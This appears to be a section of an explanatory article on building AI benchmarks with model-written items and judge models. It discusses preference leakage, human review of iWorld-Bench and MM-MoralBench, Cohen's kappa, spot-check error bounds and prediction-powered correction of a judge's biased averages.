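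GPT-5's lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro shrank from 6.1 points on the version GPT-4o wrote to 3.5 on the version Gemini wrote, so each version may slightly favour models from its writer's family. But Gemini-2.5-Pro also scored 1.6 points lower on the Gemini version, which may simply be harder. GLM-4.1V-9B lost 4.4 points and InternVL3-38B lost 5.6, both more than the 4.2 GPT-5 lost. InternVL3-38B's drop could still reflect GPT-4o's authorship, though, because its developers trained the InternVL series partly on GPT outputs.

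Two of the weaker models had also learned from GPT-written data, mPLUG-Owl2 from LLaVA's dialogues and InternLM-XComposer2-VL from ShareGPT4V's captions. Overall, mPLUG-Owl2 scored 47.6% on both versions and InternLM-XComposer2-VL scored 43.3% on both, so GPT-4o's authorship gave them no visible advantage. This is weak evidence, since guessing would score 38.1%, and models at this level may not understand the scenes well enough to benefit.

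### People who review what models dispute

For *iWorld-Bench*, Fang, Lei and colleagues (2026) had 330,000 video clips to label, too many for people to check individually. The clips are for training and testing world models, which generate video in response to actions such as moving forward or turning a camera. GPT-4o used five frames from each clip to record the type of place, the weather or lighting, and at least 15 objects. Gemini 3.0 Flash, Qwen-VL-Max and Kimi-K2.5 then each judged whether the clip's labels were accurate overall.

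All three models approved 81.4% of the annotations. People reviewed the other 18.6%, including the 0.5% that all three models had rejected, and changed 6.35% of these annotations, or 1.2% of the whole collection. They also spot-checked 10,000 of the clips that all three models had approved and found nothing to correct. For the final benchmark, Fang and colleagues selected 2,100 clips, which people checked again and graded for difficulty.

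This design concentrates human effort on the clips most likely to contain errors. But only a spot check can find a mistake that GPT-4o makes and all three checking models miss. Suppose GPT-4o gets 2% of the clips wrong, or 6,600, and each checking model misses a fifth of those errors. If the models miss errors independently, all three will miss 0.8% of them (0.2³), or about 53. If a tenth of the errors are of a kind that every model misses, more than 660 will get through.

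A random spot check of 10,000 approved clips should include about 25 of these shared errors. Fang and colleagues found none, which suggests that shared errors about visible facts, such as rain or indoor lighting, are rare in their data. Shared judgements are harder to find with a spot check. If four models describe a street as "run-down" and the reviewer agrees, nobody will record an error, although people who live there might object.

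*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and answers, based on American school science standards. Three models, from NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI, then had to agree that each item was accurate and matched its standard. A former science teacher reviewed items that had passed and found that the match with the standards was still imperfect. This was one reviewer's opinion, but it shows that a teacher may disagree even when models from different companies agree.

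Schroeder and colleagues deleted the 89 items on which the three models disagreed. Deleting them is cheaper than asking people to settle the disagreements, but it leaves only questions on which the models already agree. In a test of values, deleting disputed items could remove many of the questions that best distinguish one model's judgement from another's.

### How far a judge agrees with people

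A test that uses a judge model needs a measure of how well the judge's verdicts match people's. Percentage agreement can mislead when most answers belong in the same category, for example when people and the judge label answers as safe or unsafe and most are safe.

| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 160 | 10 |
| People say unsafe | 20 | 10 |

The judge and the human labels agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%, but a judge that labelled every answer safe would agree just as often. The judge identified only 10 of the 30 unsafe answers, about the same proportion as GPT-4o did in Noe and colleagues' study.

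Cohen's kappa, the κ used earlier to compare two models' answers, adjusts for this. Here the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, depends on how often each rater uses each label. People labelled 15% of the answers unsafe and the judge labelled 10% unsafe, so

$$p_e = 0.15 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.78, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} = 0.32$$

The judge that labels everything safe gets a kappa of 0.

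A judge's kappa with people needs to be compared with people's kappa with each other. On VLFeedback's ordinary pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.52 in both cases. GPT-4V's low kappa therefore reflects the difficulty of choosing between the answers as much as it reflects GPT-4V's judgement.

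Kappa is poorly suited to detecting preference leakage because it doesn't show which models benefit from the judge's errors. Kappa would be the same whether the 20 unsafe answers that the judge missed came equally from two models or all from the GPT-trained one. Testers therefore need to count the judge's errors separately for each model.

### How many answers people need to check

For a random sample of *n* answers, the standard error of an agreement rate *p* is

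$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 76% agreement on 200 pairs, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,750 pairs. The total number of answers hardly affects the margin, as long as the sample is a small fraction of them.

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a random sample of *n* labels contains no errors with probability $(1-e)^n$. When a spot check finds no errors, setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for *e*. For the 10,000 approved clips that Fang and colleagues spot-checked, the limit is 0.03%, or about 80 errors among 268,620 clips. This assumes a random sample and reviewers who notice every error, and the limit doubles if they notice only half.

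A large spot check can still reveal little about rare cases. If 1% of clips show rainy nights, a random sample of 10,000 will include about 100. Finding no errors in those 100 only shows that the error rate for rainy nights is probably below 3%. The same applies to questions about people from a small ethnic or religious group, so testers who care about them should sample those questions separately.

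### Correcting a judge's average

People usually can't rate every answer, but they can rate enough to estimate how far a judge's average is from theirs. Let $f_i$ be the judge's score for each of *N* answers, and let $y_j$ be a human score for each of *n* answers chosen at random. The corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average score, and the second is the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the same answers. A judge that is half a point too generous raises the first term by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, so the bias cancels out. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

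Its standard error is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}}$$

Suppose that human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.6. With 5,000 judge scores and 200 human ratings, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.045. Matching that precision with human ratings alone would take 500 ratings. The benefit depends on the correlation between judge and human scores. If it is below 0.5 in this example, the corrected average is less precise than the average of the 200 human ratings.

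In an invented comparison, a GPT judge scores 5,000 answers from each of two models on a five-point scale, and people rate a random 200 from each.

| | GPT-trained model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 4.10 | 3.95 |
| Average human score minus judge's score | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Corrected average | 3.65 | 3.80 |

The judge scores the GPT-trained model 0.15 points higher than the unrelated model, but after correction the unrelated model leads by 0.15. Given the standard errors above, the 95% interval for the corrected lead is 0.03 to 0.27, so the change of rank is probably real. With only 50 human ratings per model, the interval would include zero.

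Each model's score needs its own correction. If the tester pooled the ratings and subtracted the average bias of 0.30 from both scores, the GPT-trained model would still lead by 0.15. Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias didn't help in the experiments on preference leakage either.

The human-rated answers must also be a random sample, or the tester must know each answer's chance of selection. Reviewers changed 6.35% of the disputed labels in iWorld-Bench, about five times the rate for the whole collection. Someone who checked only the disputed clips would greatly overestimate how often GPT-4o was wrong.

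This method corrects the scores but leaves the questions unchanged. If GPT wrote questions that suit GPT-trained models, those models could still score higher when impartial humans rate the answers. To detect this, testers need questions from another source, as in the Gemini version of MM-MoralBench.

### When human review fails

Reviewers may accept a machine's draft because it is in front of them. In iWorld-Bench, reviewers saw GPT-4o's annotations and the decisions of three checking models while they worked. Based on the published shares, at least two of the three models rejected about 11,200 annotations, but reviewers changed only about 3,900 in total. They therefore kept at least 7,300 GPT-4o annotations that most of the checking models had rejected.

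The reviewers may well have been right, since Fang and colleagues had asked the checking models to be conservative, and a model could have rejected a long list for one missing object. But the ten volunteers worked quickly, spending about 1,200 hours on 71,380 clips, or roughly a minute per clip. A simple experiment would help show whether GPT-4o's draft influenced their judgements. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would describe the frames before seeing any annotation, and the other half would work from the draft. If the first group's descriptions differed from GPT-4o's in important ways more often than the second group's did, the draft was probably influencing the second group.

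A draft can also limit which topics reviewers think about. This may be one reason why Sorensen and colleagues' annotators almost never added a missing item when they checked GPT-4's lists of values. A better check would have people write their own lists first and then compare them with the model's.

People can create such gaps without GPT. Raza and colleagues chose to tag age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and sport, so their breakdown of results by social group doesn't cover disability or religion, however carefully the five tags are checked.

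**Disagreement about values.** When reviewers disagree on a moral question, there may be no error for a senior colleague to correct. In the human study behind MM-MoralBench's vignettes, 96.5% of respondents judged the fairness violations morally wrong, but only 82.1% said the same of the loyalty violations. An answer key that treats every violation as morally wrong would therefore count nearly a fifth of the loyalty judgements as mistakes. Those figures are for the original vignettes, and Yan and colleagues don't report a similar survey for the variants GPT-4o generated.

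A benchmark can preserve this disagreement by publishing the share of people who chose each answer. Testers could then compare a model's probability of calling an act wrong with the share of people who do. A model that calls a disputed act wrong every time would no longer get a perfect score.

Small, unrepresentative groups reviewed all three benchmarks. The three annotators for MM-MoralBench came from one research institution. The ten experts for HumaniBench were in-house volunteers, balanced by gender and drawn from four cultural backgrounds. That panel is reasonable for finding careless mistakes, but ten people can't represent the public on questions of value.

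Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make the results more stable without making them more representative. Suppose 30% of the public would reject a label, but only 10% of researchers would. A majority vote of three randomly chosen members of the public would reject it about 22% of the time, compared with about 3% for three researchers. Adding more researchers would bring that 3% even closer to zero.

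A benchmark's language and culture may also affect scores. On a Chinese version of MM-MoralBench, GPT-4o's overall score fell from 72.6% to 56.3%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell only from 71.0% to 67.0%. Yan and colleagues attribute the general drop to linguistic and cultural differences. The scores don't show whether a model understood Chinese less well or judged the scenarios differently.

An annotator who pastes in a GPT model's verdict is not providing an independent human rating. In the comparison above, suppose that a third of the human ratings for each model were copied from the GPT judge. The human and judge scores would match on those answers, so both corrections would shrink by a third, from −0.45 to −0.30 and from −0.15 to −0.10. The corrected averages would be 3.80 and 3.85, and the unrelated model's lead would fall from 0.15 to 0.05.

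Raters could explain their scores aloud, as PixMo's annotators did when describing images. Recording them makes copying from GPT slower and easier to notice, though they could still consult it first. In-house reviewers are probably easier to supervise than anonymous crowd workers, but they are a less representative group.

Labelling all 330,000 iWorld-Bench clips with GPT-4o cost about $518, and the three checking models cost another $2,800. Volunteers reviewed only a fifth of the clips, which took 1,200 hours and would have cost $18,000 at $15 an hour. Human checks on answers to moral dilemmas would cost more per answer, because judging one takes longer than checking the weather in a video and several people should rate each answer.

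A correction for a few models takes much less work. For the two-model comparison above, three people could each rate all 400 answers in a combined 40 hours, at two minutes per answer. However, the work grows with every model on a leaderboard, because each one needs its own sample.

### Human raters or an unrelated judge

Using a judge model unrelated to GPT is a cheaper way to avoid GPT's bias than using human raters, but it is hard to show that a judge is unrelated. Many developers don't disclose which models' outputs they trained on, and even Llama may share a bias with GPT-4o. Human raters avoid much of this difficulty because the tester can measure how far the judge's scores are from theirs for each model, without knowing which models were trained on another's outputs.

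An unrelated judge may also have faults, such as the agreement bias that Andrade and colleagues found. In iWorld-Bench, models from three other families seem to have worked well as checkers of visible facts, and people found nothing to correct in the approved sample. There is no comparable evidence that unrelated judges can replace people on questions about what is considerate, offensive or fair.

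Which model family a judge comes from matters less once a tester has a random sample of human ratings to correct its scores. The best judge is then the one whose differences from the human ratings are most consistent, even if it is a GPT model. If a GPT judge overrated every answer from a GPT-trained model by exactly 0.45 points, the correction would remove the whole bias without making the result less precise. An unrelated judge with no average bias but erratic scores would give a less precise result, because its differences from the human ratings would vary more.

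Unrelated judges are still useful for choosing which answers people should check. A tester could have people rate every answer on which a GPT judge and an unrelated judge disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the ratings so that each group counts in proportion to its size. With the clips that Fang and colleagues checked, each disputed clip would count once and each clip from the approved sample about 27 times.
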